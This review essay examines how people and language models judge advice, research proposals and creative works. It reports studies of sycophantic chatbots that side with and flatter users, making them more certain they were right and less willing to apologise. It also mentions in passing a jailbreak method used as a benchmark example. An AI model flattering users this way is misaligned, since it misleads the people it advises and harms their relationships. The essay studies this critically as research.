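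Levari and colleagues also note two limits to their findings. The game tested advice on how to do something, and a successful investor who can't teach investing may still give good tips on what to buy. Players had only a few minutes to use what they had read, and someone with weeks to practise might benefit from a longer list. Levari and colleagues suggest that a reader may only be able to act on one or two suggestions at a time, so the rest don't help. If so, a reader could correctly judge that the longer advice contained more good ideas but wrongly believe it had helped her more.

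### Replies that take the user's side

Personal advice has no objective score, and the adviser may know what the recipient would like to hear. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with or flatters its user too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people rate sycophantic advice and how it affects them.

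They first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but eleven AI models cleared the writer 51% of the time on average. Tossing a coin would also have cleared about half of the writers, so this figure alone doesn't separate flattery from poor judgement. The researchers' general advice questions are better evidence that the models favour users. On those questions, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more than human advisers, who endorsed it 39% of the time.

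Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared replies that approved of the user with replies that disapproved. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts. Forum users had blamed the writer, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one reply, wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o wrote the approving replies, then rewrote them to disapprove, using the forum's arguments but keeping its original style. A difference in polish is therefore unlikely to explain the ratings.

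In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one. Participants answered on seven-point scales, except for the trust questions, which ran from 0 to 7.

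| | Imagined conflict, replies varied in warmth | Imagined conflict, replies labelled human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
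| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the approving replies higher on every measure of quality and trust, and were more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise or change after reading them. In their messages to the other person, half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Participants rated a reply higher when they believed a person had written it, by 0.64 points for quality and 1.09 for moral trust. But the authorship label made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their view of the quarrel.

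Participants also did not seem to notice the flattery. They often called the approving model "objective" or "fair", and in the earlier version they did so about as often as participants who had used the disapproving one. A possible reason, according to Stanford University (2026), is that the chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right. When asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

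### Was the preferred advice really worse?

In the imagined conflicts, advice counts as good if it matches the forum's verdict. The voters had no stake in the quarrel, but they heard only one side of it and share the norms of one online community. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when crowd workers supplied the verdicts. In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science*, they accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use a chatbot as an outside opinion, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

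The live chats have no such standard. Nobody decided who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, and the experimental condition determined whether the model approved or disapproved. The chatbot must have condemned some people unfairly, and they had good reason to rate it poorly. Being less willing to apologise is also a fault only if an apology was due. The imagined conflicts are therefore more useful evidence of judging ability, although the real ones are closer to how people use chatbots.

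No experiment followed the participants to see whether the friendship recovered. Intentions to apologise and messages written for a survey don't measure that outcome, though they are closer to it than ratings are.

The comparison also lacks a neutral adviser, so the table doesn't show whether approving replies raised people's confidence or disapproving ones lowered it. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took neutral replies as mild approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one that presented several points of view without taking a side. In a study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the flattering AI were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than those who talked to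 the neutral one. Blaming the other person and considering their perspective are different from believing one was in the right, but the result is a reason to think that some of the effect in the table comes from the disapproval.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results also help show whether people fail to see quality or want something else, a question that came up with brainstormers. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two AIs. Participants thought the flattering one gave much more emotional support and recognition, but they rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. When another 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who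 chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

So part of the preference is for company. A person who wants to feel understood and picks the AI that makes her feel understood has judged correctly by her own standard, but a developer or researcher who treats her choice as a judgment of the advice is misreading it. Over three weeks of regular conversations, people with the flattering AI found it more helpful and said they were more likely to act on its advice than people with the neutral one. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), an effect that ratings of a single conversation could not have shown.

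### Why agreement passes for accuracy

Trusting people who agree with you looks like vanity, but it can be a reasonable way to judge an adviser when you never learn the right answers. If you and an adviser both try to find the truth and make independent mistakes, you will agree more often with a better adviser. Suppose each question has two possible answers, you are right with probability *p* and she is right with probability *q*. You agree when both of you are right or both wrong:

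agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

How often an adviser agrees with you is a weaker clue to their accuracy when you are less accurate yourself, so it is weakest for the people who most need advice. If you are right 71% of the time, you will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62.6% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54.2%. The 20-point difference in their accuracy becomes an 8.4-point difference in agreement. In general, the difference in accuracy is multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is your own accuracy. If you are right 59% of the time, the factor is 0.18, and a 20-point difference becomes 3.6 points. If you are guessing, the factor is zero, and you agree with every adviser half the time.

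Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested how people use advice. In nine experiments, 360 participants answered questions, saw an answer from a computer-generated adviser and then gave a final answer. In one task they judged which of two boxes held more dots, and in the other they dated events of the twentieth century. Some of those who dated events learned the right answer after each question. After getting to know two advisers one at a time, participants could choose which to consult.

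| Advisers on offer | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or less accurate | 57% chose the more accurate | 45% (no clear preference) | 67% chose the more accurate |
| More or less agreeable | 61% chose the more agreeable | 63% chose the more agreeable | 52% (no clear preference) |
| Accurate or agreeable | No clear preference | No clear preference | 83% chose the accurate one |

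The bottom row is the most relevant to chatbots. In the dates version of that contest, the agreeable adviser's answers clustered around the participant's own guess, and the accurate adviser's clustered around the true year. The accurate adviser reduced participants' average error by 9.7 years, and the agreeable one reduced it by 1.5 years. Without feedback, people still chose the two about equally often overall, though some always picked the agreeable adviser and others always picked the accurate one. With feedback, most people could see the difference after 10 or 15 questions with each adviser.

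Jaquiery and Yeung expected people without feedback to favour the agreeable adviser in that comparison, but on average they did not. The result in the middle row is also less clear than it looks, because the difference between the groups with and without feedback was not statistically significant. People seem to prefer the adviser who agrees with them when two advisers are otherwise alike, but they also seem to take accuracy into account.

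The reasoning behind the formula fails when the adviser's answer depends on the recipient's. A chatbot that has inferred what its user hopes to hear will often agree with her no matter how bad her idea is, and she will take its agreement as independent support.

### Catching a poor judge of advice

These studies suggest two ways to test a person or model that judges advice. The first is to add a few true but useless suggestions to a piece of advice. If the rating rises, the judge is probably rewarding the number of suggestions. The second is to write up the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and have the judge rate an approving and a disapproving reply to each version. A judge who prefers the approving reply both times is rewarding approval, since the two approving replies can't both be right about who should apologise.

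The effect of confidence should be tested the same way, by stating the same advice flatly in one version and hedging it in another, though there is less evidence about confidence. Jaquiery and Yeung cite earlier studies in which people gave more weight to advice when the adviser sounded confident. Those studies measured how much the advice influenced people, not how they rated it, and following a confident adviser is sensible if she tends to be more confident when she is right. If she always sounds certain, her confidence doesn't help the listener tell when she is right.

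A more direct test is to give people advice known to be wrong and see whether they follow it. In the first experiment of *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 370 university students reviewed résumés, with up to 45 seconds for each. Without advice they were right 68.2% of the time. Correct advice raised this by 4.5 points to 72.7%, and incorrect advice lowered it by 10.6 points to 57.6%. Students who could recognise bad advice would have ignored it and stayed near 68%. At these rates, the advice would have to be right about 70% of the time for students to do as well with it as without it.

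Most advisers in ordinary life may well meet that standard. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that advice almost always improved the decisions of untrained participants. In most conditions, they also did better than the adviser. They responded to signs of how good the advice was, but not strongly enough. Someone who judges advice poorly can therefore still gain by taking it, as long as the adviser is good and isn't trying to please them.

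## Picking research ideas before the experiments are run

Like someone weighing advice, a researcher has to choose a project before knowing how it will turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers spent an average of 103.4 hours trying out each of 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Anyone who could tell a good idea from a hopeless one by reading a page about it would save weeks of work.

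Research ideas are also useful for studying judgement because some can be tested objectively. If two methods do the same job, researchers can run both on the same tests and see which scores higher. Most ideas cannot be compared this way, so other studies have relied on expert opinion, journal rank or citations.

### What models propose

In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared a language model's research ideas with those of researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Experts judged the model's ideas more novel. According to *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model's advantage narrowed in a follow-up where the same researchers had people carry out some of the ideas. The experts may still have been right about novelty, since a new idea can fail.

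Zhong and colleagues had six newer language models search a collection of literature from four areas of AI research, up to the end of 2025, and write research proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. They measured how much the proposals and papers overlapped in the earlier work they cited and in their ideas. A judge model assessed the overlap in ideas by comparing short summaries of the problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

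Papers by different people rarely match closely either, so Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another and called the result the human level. In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, the papers scored 20.8 out of 100 for shared citations and 13.6 for shared ideas. Across all areas, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. These percentages measure resemblance, not the share of proposals that were as good as a published paper.

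The models' proposals addressed the same problems as researchers' work far more often than they used the same approaches. Generating more proposals didn't help much. For two of the models, Zhong and colleagues raised the number of proposals from 300 to match the number of human papers in each area, up to 17 times as many, and the scores levelled off well below the human level.

Resemblance to published work is a doubtful measure of good taste, though. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched more human ideas than the other five models but got the lowest marks from human reviewers. Zhong and colleagues had eleven people with reviewing experience assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Each document got two reviews, and the table gives the average scores out of 100.

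| | 2026 papers | Model proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The proposals were nearly as well presented as the papers, but reviewers thought them much less likely to succeed. The comparison itself may explain some of that gap. Reviewers believed 86% of the proposals were AI work, against 39% of the papers, so any who distrust AI research could have marked the proposals down. The papers had also been selected in a way the proposals had not, because their authors had carried out the work and thought the results worth publishing.

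Expected success is also a prediction, since nobody ran the proposed experiments. This matters most for proposals that resembled no 2026 paper. They scored 26 points lower than the papers on expected success, while proposals that did resemble one scored 15 points lower. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than opportunities researchers had overlooked, but this follows only if reviewers can predict which unusual ideas will work.

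Models may also propose a narrow range of ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each of the published papers they studied, then asked nine models for a new idea based on those works. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate strands of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. The task may exaggerate the difference, because giving a model a short list of papers encourages it to connect them. If the range is that narrow, a judge has fewer distinct ideas to choose from.

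### Which of two methods worked better?

Wen and colleagues asked judges to predict which of two methods for the same goal would do better. They collected pairs of methods that published papers had compared on at least three benchmarks, which are standard tests. The winner was the method that did better on more of them. In one example, both methods aim to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, and the better one succeeds more often. The judges worked from summaries of each method, written by a language model, that left out the results.

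Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in natural language processing. The experts had published an average of about 19 papers and spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system got 29 of the same pairs right (64.4%) and scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs. Each test pair included at least one method published after the model's training data ended, so the result could not have been in that data.

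The experts' score is weaker evidence against their judgment than it seems. A panel whose true accuracy was 60% would get 22 or fewer of 45 pairs right about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues also describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and their system did 13 points worse on them than on the full test. Experts might well do better than chance on ordinary pairs.

Still, the experts seem to have had little shared insight into these pairs. Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but the majority included the expert's own vote, and five people tossing coins would reach about 69%. They also made at least one kind of mistake consistently. Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematical method had lost, and the experts often chose that method.

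### When 50% is better than guessing

Wen and colleagues report that off-the-shelf models did no better than random guessing, with GPT-4.1 at about 51% even when it could search for papers. That conclusion depends on their scoring. Language models often favour an option because of where it appears, so the researchers showed each pair of methods twice, with the order swapped, and counted the model as right only if it picked the better method both times.

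Under that rule, a model that guesses separately for each order scores 25%, because it must guess correctly both times. A model that always names the first method scores 0. A guessing model scores 50% only if it picks the same method in both orders. Each expert answered only once per pair, so an expert who guessed would score 50%.

We can work out what a model might have scored if it had answered only once. Let *s* be the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, and *i* the share on which its answer changes with the order. On those inconsistent pairs it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy on a single attempt is

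accuracy when asked once = s + i/2

The inconsistent pairs make up at most 1 − s of the total, so the accuracy lies between s and (1 + s)/2.

The other main study of this kind uses the same rule. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked models which of two methods would score higher on a particular benchmark. They say guessing would score about 25% on their measure. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after it, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The table shows what the reported scores could mean for a judge who answers once.

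| Judge | Right in both orders | Possible accuracy when asked once |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: GPT-4.1, untrained | 51.4% | 51–76% |
| Wen and colleagues: trained system, all pairs | 77.0% | 77–89% |
| Wen and colleagues: trained system, 45 pairs | 64.4% | 64–82% |
| Wen and colleagues: expert majority, 45 pairs | (asked once) | 48.9% |
| Mule and colleagues: GPT-5 | 61.1% | 61–81% |
| Mule and colleagues: trained Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 77–89% |

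So we can't tell from the untrained GPT-4.1's score alone whether it was guessing or was right three times in four. The comparison with the experts is safer, because the rule can only lower the system's score. The system's lead over them was at least the reported 15.5 points, though that is only seven of the 45 pairs.

### What the trained judges may have learned

A trained judge could do well on such tests without any insight into whether a method will work. It could simply pick the more modern method, since newer methods usually beat older ones. Nearly all the models that Mule and colleagues trained leaned towards newer methods on the easiest pairs. One model, trained to explain its choices, often justified a pick by calling it "more recent", although the descriptions included no dates.

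Wen and colleagues checked their system for the same fault. It did about equally well whether the newer or the older method had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did not mislead it. They also had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% of the time when it pointed to the wrong one. The system therefore benefited from features like these, or from real qualities that go with them, but it still did well when they were misleading.

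The training data give another reason to doubt Mule and colleagues' result. They built their pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores of many methods on one benchmark, and split the methods on each leaderboard between training and testing. Their model had therefore learned which other methods did well on the benchmarks it was tested on. When they tested it on leaderboards from outside natural language processing, its score fell from 77.1% to 45.7%, while GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best of their other trained versions reached 49.1%. All these scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing afresh each time, but the trained models had lost most of their lead.

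Even so, the trained model showed one sign of real judgement. It chose more accurately between methods whose scores were further apart, as a good judge should. It was right on 70.9% of pairs about one standard deviation apart and 85.6% of pairs two apart. GPT-5 did no better on the larger differences, scoring 61.9% and 61.3%.

Unpublished ideas are the hardest test, because published comparisons usually feature a method that its authors were pleased with. Wen and colleagues ran their system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out by hand, and it picked correctly in 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. If baselines won most of the time, always picking the baseline could do as well as the system.

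### Journal tier as a yardstick

Most research has no leaderboard, so Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the standing of the journal that published an article as a measure of its quality. The management experts on the team sorted 19 journals into four tiers, and the team took 30 articles from each tier. They reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical framing but not its methods, results, author names or journal. Judges had to say which tier each pitch came from.

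| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| One journal editor or board member, average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on past articles | 59.2% |

The majority votes exclude pitches with tied votes, which were 31 of the 120 for the editors and board members. On average, only about three editors or board members rated each pitch, so their majority vote was weak.

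A journal's tier is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, because editors accept articles partly for their data, methods and results, which the judges did not see. A modest idea with excellent data may end up in a top journal, and a fine idea with a poor sample may not. Authors also choose where to submit, and reviewers often disagree, with an average kappa of only 0.17 across 48 studies. The test also excludes ideas that no journal accepted. Gong and colleagues add that a model trained on this record may learn its bias towards incremental work over novel work. A perfect judge of ideas would therefore score below 100% on the test, by an unknown amount.

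Naming a pitch's tier also requires knowing where the field draws the lines between tiers. Six of the eleven frontier models never placed a single pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in one tier. When Gong and colleagues instead asked models to choose between two pitches, three of the frontier models chose correctly 74% to 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on this task before training and 84.3% after it. Untrained models could already put pitches in order fairly well, so much of the trained models' lead in naming tiers must have come from learning how to use the scale.

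The same may be true of the editors. They hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to (kappa of 0.047) but agreed somewhat better on how pitches ranked (0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses). Gong and colleagues did not ask the editors to compare pairs of pitches, so we can't tell whether they would have matched the models.

Gong and colleagues argue that their trained models learned more than superficial cues, since untrained models would otherwise have picked up on those cues too. This argument is weak, because an untrained model has had no chance to learn which cues go with which tier. Their test with shorter pitches is more informative. When they cut each pitch to a brief statement of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 still named the right tier 49.2% of the time, down from 55.0%. The smaller trained model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had probably learned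 superficial cues from the longer pitches. Comparing the two models only on full pitches would have favored the wrong one.

### Citations as a yardstick

Citations are another measure available for nearly every paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same field and year, one with many more citations than the other, and asked models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. They trained models on 720,341 pairs. Their best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, and GPT-5.4, which they had not trained, on 81.6%.

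The scoring here also uses the both-orders rule, so guessing separately for each order would earn 25%. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 5.3%, almost certainly because it picked the same position, first or second, nearly every time. A reader who assumed that chance was 50% might wrongly conclude that the model tended to prefer the wrong answer.

GPT-5.4's high score doesn't show that it can predict success, because the papers in that test came out before 2025 and the model may have learned during its training which of them became well known. The trained models' results on 2025 papers are more convincing. The best of these models scored 83.1%, and training still improved scores on papers published after the underlying models were released.

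An abstract also describes finished work, often with its results, so someone judging it knows more than a researcher choosing a project. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they also depend on the topic's popularity, the authors' fame and the journal's standing, and an important paper may go unnoticed for years. Tong and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing papers linked to the same faculty member and papers on closely matched topics, and the gains from training remained. Their citation-trained judge also did well at predicting online attention and reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference. It may be detecting something valuable, or fashionable topics could score higher on all three measures.

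Tong and colleagues then used a judge trained on citations to train a model that proposes ideas. Nobody carried out the ideas, but three other language models preferred the new proposals to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the judge was untrained, the figure was 73.0%, so training the judge on citations added 8.5 points.

### Novelty and soundness

Judge models also have trouble with the qualities that reviewers usually assess. Zhong and colleagues cite three studies from 2026. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria found that judge models disagreed with experts about which ideas were novel. Ho and colleagues found that judge models rated unsound ideas as sound. Baig, Joren and Benton found that models did worse than experts at comparing AI safety research proposals.

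Wen and colleagues describe an automated research system whose developers did not trust judge models to choose among its output. The developers picked three of 256 candidate papers by hand, and a conference workshop accepted one.

These failures don't contradict the benchmark results. When the standard is what other experts think, experts have an advantage they lack on a benchmark, because they share training and tastes with the people who set the standard. Soundness ought to be less a matter of opinion than novelty, so passing unsound ideas is a more serious problem in a judge used as a filter than misjudging novelty.

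Experts don't all share the same taste either. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven researchers in quantum algorithms compare pairs of research proposals. The researchers disagreed about some pairs, particularly when each proposal was better in a different way. When two researchers disagree like this, neither is necessarily mistaken, but a judge model that agreed with one would look wrong to the other.

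### Bad luck, bad judgement or too little practice

At least three things could explain why the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance. The results may have been impossible to foresee, the experts may have reasoned badly, or they may never have had the feedback they needed to learn the skill.

The trained system predicted most of the results from the same kind of summary, so they were not just luck. We don't know how much better a judge could do. Some results are flukes, and a few of the labels are wrong. In the last round of checks, Wen and colleagues' annotators still found errors in 2.5% of the examples they reviewed.

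The experts' bias towards mathematical methods is bad judgement that a warning might correct, but it can't fully explain their errors. GPT-4.1's skill was doubtful before training and clearly good after it practised on 6,000 pairs with known results, although the summaries hadn't changed. A researcher may see the outcomes of only a few dozen of her own projects in a career, often long after she has forgotten why she chose them.

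Training was not enough without background knowledge. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Training a model to give reasons didn't help either. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% when Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, against 77.0% when they trained it to give only the answer. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was poor, since the model wrote it while still close to guessing. Gong and colleagues saw a similar gap on management pitches, where a model trained to reason step by step scored 40.3% and every model trained to answer directly scored at least 55%.

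The main obstacle to choosing between two methods with a measurable result seems to be a lack of feedback. Training on journal tiers partly taught a local convention about where the lines between them fall. Researchers have no agreed standard to learn from when judging which problems are worth years of work, and we can't use the studies to distinguish poor judgement from a difference of taste on that question.

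Like the studies of prose, these studies don't test the accuracy claim in people, but they do suggest when judging could be worthwhile. At the average time Wen and colleagues report, a laboratory with two rival methods could spend about 207 hours trying both, or half that trying only the one its judge prefers. A judge as accurate as their system was on published methods would pick the worse one at most about one time in four. Those mistakes would often be between methods that perform about equally well, where the wrong choice matters least. For an idea unlike anything published, the only evidence of how accurate the judge would be comes from the 33 unpublished pairs.

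## Forecasting which new creative works will succeed

A film studio that turns down a script rarely learns what the film would have earned unless a rival makes it, whereas a laboratory that chooses the wrong method can still test the other one later. United Artists, Universal and Disney all passed on *Star Wars*, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. Stories like this are poor evidence that studios judge badly, because people seldom retell the many rejections that saved a studio money.

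*Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (Berg, 2016) uses the term creative forecasting for the skill of predicting how new ideas will turn out. For a creative work, that means predicting how well it will do with its audience. Creators do this when they decide which of their own ideas to finish, and managers, such as producers and commissioning editors, do it when they decide which works reach the public. Audiences do it when a company asks test viewers how a film will do.

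A forecaster predicts what other people will like, so a producer can hate a song and still be right that it will sell. We can check that forecast against how the audience responds, without asking experts which song is better. But the response depends partly on luck, so even a good forecaster will often be wrong.

### Circus acts and the people who book them

Berg studied the circus, where performers usually devise the acts and managers choose which ones go into a show. According to Lee (2016), he worked with a former creative director for Cirque du Soleil and a veteran performer to collect more than 150 videos of acts from around the world.

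The forecasters were 339 circus professionals from 43 countries: 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 who did both. Berg also recruited 150 laypeople. Each forecaster watched 10 videos drawn at random from a pool of 100 and estimated what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance.

Berg then showed the videos to 13,248 members of the public, roughly 80 to 130 per act. Each person watched one act and rated it on a seven-point scale. Viewers could also share the video by email or on social media and give some or all of a small cash bonus to the performers. The gifts are a useful check on the ratings because they cost viewers money.

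Berg scored the forecasts by comparing them with these responses. Only the forecasts of sharing are on the same scale as the outcome, a percentage of viewers. For liking and money, the forecasters gave percentages, while the audience gave ratings and gifts. A claim that someone overestimated an act is therefore easiest to interpret as meaning that they placed it too high relative to the other acts.

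In one study, creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers or laypeople did. Managers did no better than laypeople, and people who both created and managed scored between creators and managers. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*, by the editor of the journal that published the study, reports that laypeople beat managers on one measure of accuracy. Writing for Your Life's *Run It By Your Peers* reports that creators were about twice as accurate as managers and test audiences at predicting how often people would share a video. This figure is second-hand, and "twice as accurate" could mean several things.

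Much of the difference came from unconventional acts, which managers tended to undervalue in favour of conventional ones. Some novel acts did poorly, but some of the most successful videos in the study were highly novel, and creators were better at spotting those. Most of the managers had once been creators themselves, so past experience of making acts did not prevent this bias.

Berg attributes the managers' errors to their role. He argues that creators search for unusual combinations before they evaluate anything, whereas managers immediately compare an idea with what has worked before. The field study can't establish this because people weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, and performers who become managers may always have had more conventional taste. Managers also book acts for people who buy circus tickets, whereas the audience in the study was an online sample of the general public,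 so some of their errors may have been sound judgements about a different audience.

Creators forecast their own acts poorly, overestimating how successful they would be. This is a different error from the one in the managers' forecasts. A performer who overrates all her acts by the same amount can still pick the best of them. Her bias matters when someone compares her forecast with another performer's, as a manager would if he asked everyone to predict their own success. A competition in which creators vote on each other's acts, as Berg suggests, avoids the problem as long as nobody votes on their own.

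### Six minutes of inventing

Berg tested whether the job itself matters by randomly assigning people to roles in a laboratory experiment. One group spent a few minutes thinking up new products, while the other spent the time writing criteria for evaluating new products. Both groups then ranked the same four product ideas by how well they expected each to do with consumers. Berg knew the correct order because he had already tested the ideas on consumers. The best idea was highly novel.

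People who had spent six minutes inventing were significantly more likely to put the best idea first than people who had spent six minutes writing criteria. *Who Recognizes the Truly Good Ideas?*, a blog post by the consultancy borisgloger, reports rates of 77% for the inventors and 51% for the criteria writers, compared with 25% for guessing. A 26-point gain from six minutes' work is very large, and because the roles were assigned at random, differences in taste or career can't explain it.

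But the best idea was also novel, so inventing may have raised people's scores on this test by making them favour novelty regardless of merit, without improving their judgement. A second set of ideas, in which the most novel one was the worst, would tell the two explanations apart. If inventing improves judgement, inventors should rank that idea low.

The comparison also doesn't show whether inventing ideas improved people's forecasts or writing criteria made them worse, perhaps by fixing their attention on features of past successes. If inventing helps, a company should have its managers think up ideas before a selection meeting, but if writing criteria hurts, they should see the ideas before writing any criteria.

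### Why the second favourite often wins

Most creators judge their ideas long before a manager or an audience sees them. Walsh (2019) describes five experiments in which Berg tested how well people do this. Participants got a creative problem, such as designing fitness equipment or something to keep people awake in self-driving cars. They came up with three rough ideas, ranked them from most to least promising, and developed one. Separate samples of experts and consumers then rated how creative the results were.

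The rankings were right when people spent only a little time developing their ideas. When they spent longer, the ideas they had ranked second ended up the most creative. This pattern recurred across the experiments, so people probably weren't ranking at random. They could tell a promising idea from a poor one but regularly ranked the most promising one too low.

Independent raters found that the second-ranked ideas were more abstract than the first-ranked ones. Berg's explanation is that a concrete idea's merits are visible because it is already partly developed, while a vague idea has more room to improve but its merits are harder to see. In an experiment that supported this, he had some participants ask why an idea was good and others ask how it was good. Asking "why" tends to make people think more abstractly, and participants who did so got better at identifying their best idea at the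 outset.

People who must choose quickly could reasonably take their favourite, because a vaguer idea won't have time to improve enough to match it. For people with more time, Berg suggests developing two ideas, starting with the riskier one. His advice for longer lists is less specific, because his participants had only three or four ideas each. He expects the best of ten or twenty ideas to rank somewhere in the top half, below the favourite.

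If each person developed a single idea, as Walsh describes, the study compared people who developed their first choice with others who developed their second. In that case, the result shows that second choices did better on average, but not how often a person's second choice would have beaten their own first. The ideas were also rated on creativity, which is only one of the things that make a product sell.

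This finding differs from what Girotra and colleagues saw with product design students, whose rankings of their ideas hardly predicted what panels thought of them. Those students had more ideas to rank, and nobody developed the ideas further. Neither experiment shows much about how well people rank ideas after years of practice in one field.

### Does uncertainty make people reject new ideas?

Managers may also undervalue novel works because backing them is uncomfortable. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, tested whether uncertainty makes people dislike creativity even if they don't admit it.

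In the first experiment, Mueller and colleagues told 28 people that they might receive extra money through a lottery, which a pilot study had shown to make people feel uncertain. Another 45 people heard nothing about a lottery. Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort words into paired categories. On this measure, someone has a negative association with creativity if they sort faster when "novel" and "inventive" share a key with "vomit" and "poison" than when they share one with "rainbow" and "cake". The researchers compared each person's associations with creativity to their associations with practicality.

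The people expecting a lottery averaged 0.15 on this scale, where positive scores favour practicality, and the others averaged −0.23. When Mueller and colleagues asked both groups directly about creativity and practicality, they gave similar answers and were positive about both.

The second experiment comes closer to testing judgment. Half of 140 students wrote an essay arguing that every problem has more than one correct solution, and the other half argued that every problem has only one. They then rated the creativity of an idea for a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, to cool the foot and reduce blisters. Students who had argued for a single correct solution rated it 5.06 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it 5.76.

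An earlier group of 36 students, who wrote no essay, rated the shoe's creativity at 5.82. This suggests that arguing for a single solution lowered the ratings and that arguing for several did not raise them, although the earlier students answered slightly different questions.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the hidden bias interfered with people's ability to recognise a creative idea, but the bias they measured accounts for only about an eighth of the effect that the type of essay had on ratings. That effect was 0.64 points after they adjusted for other differences between students, and 0.56 points after they also adjusted for each student's score on the implicit test.

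A bigger limitation is that the students had only one idea to rate. Those who gave lower marks may have been harsher about everything, in which case they would have ranked a set of ideas in the same order as the others. Scoring every idea 0.7 points lower wouldn't change which one a manager picks from a list, but it could make her reject more ideas if she uses a fixed cutoff.

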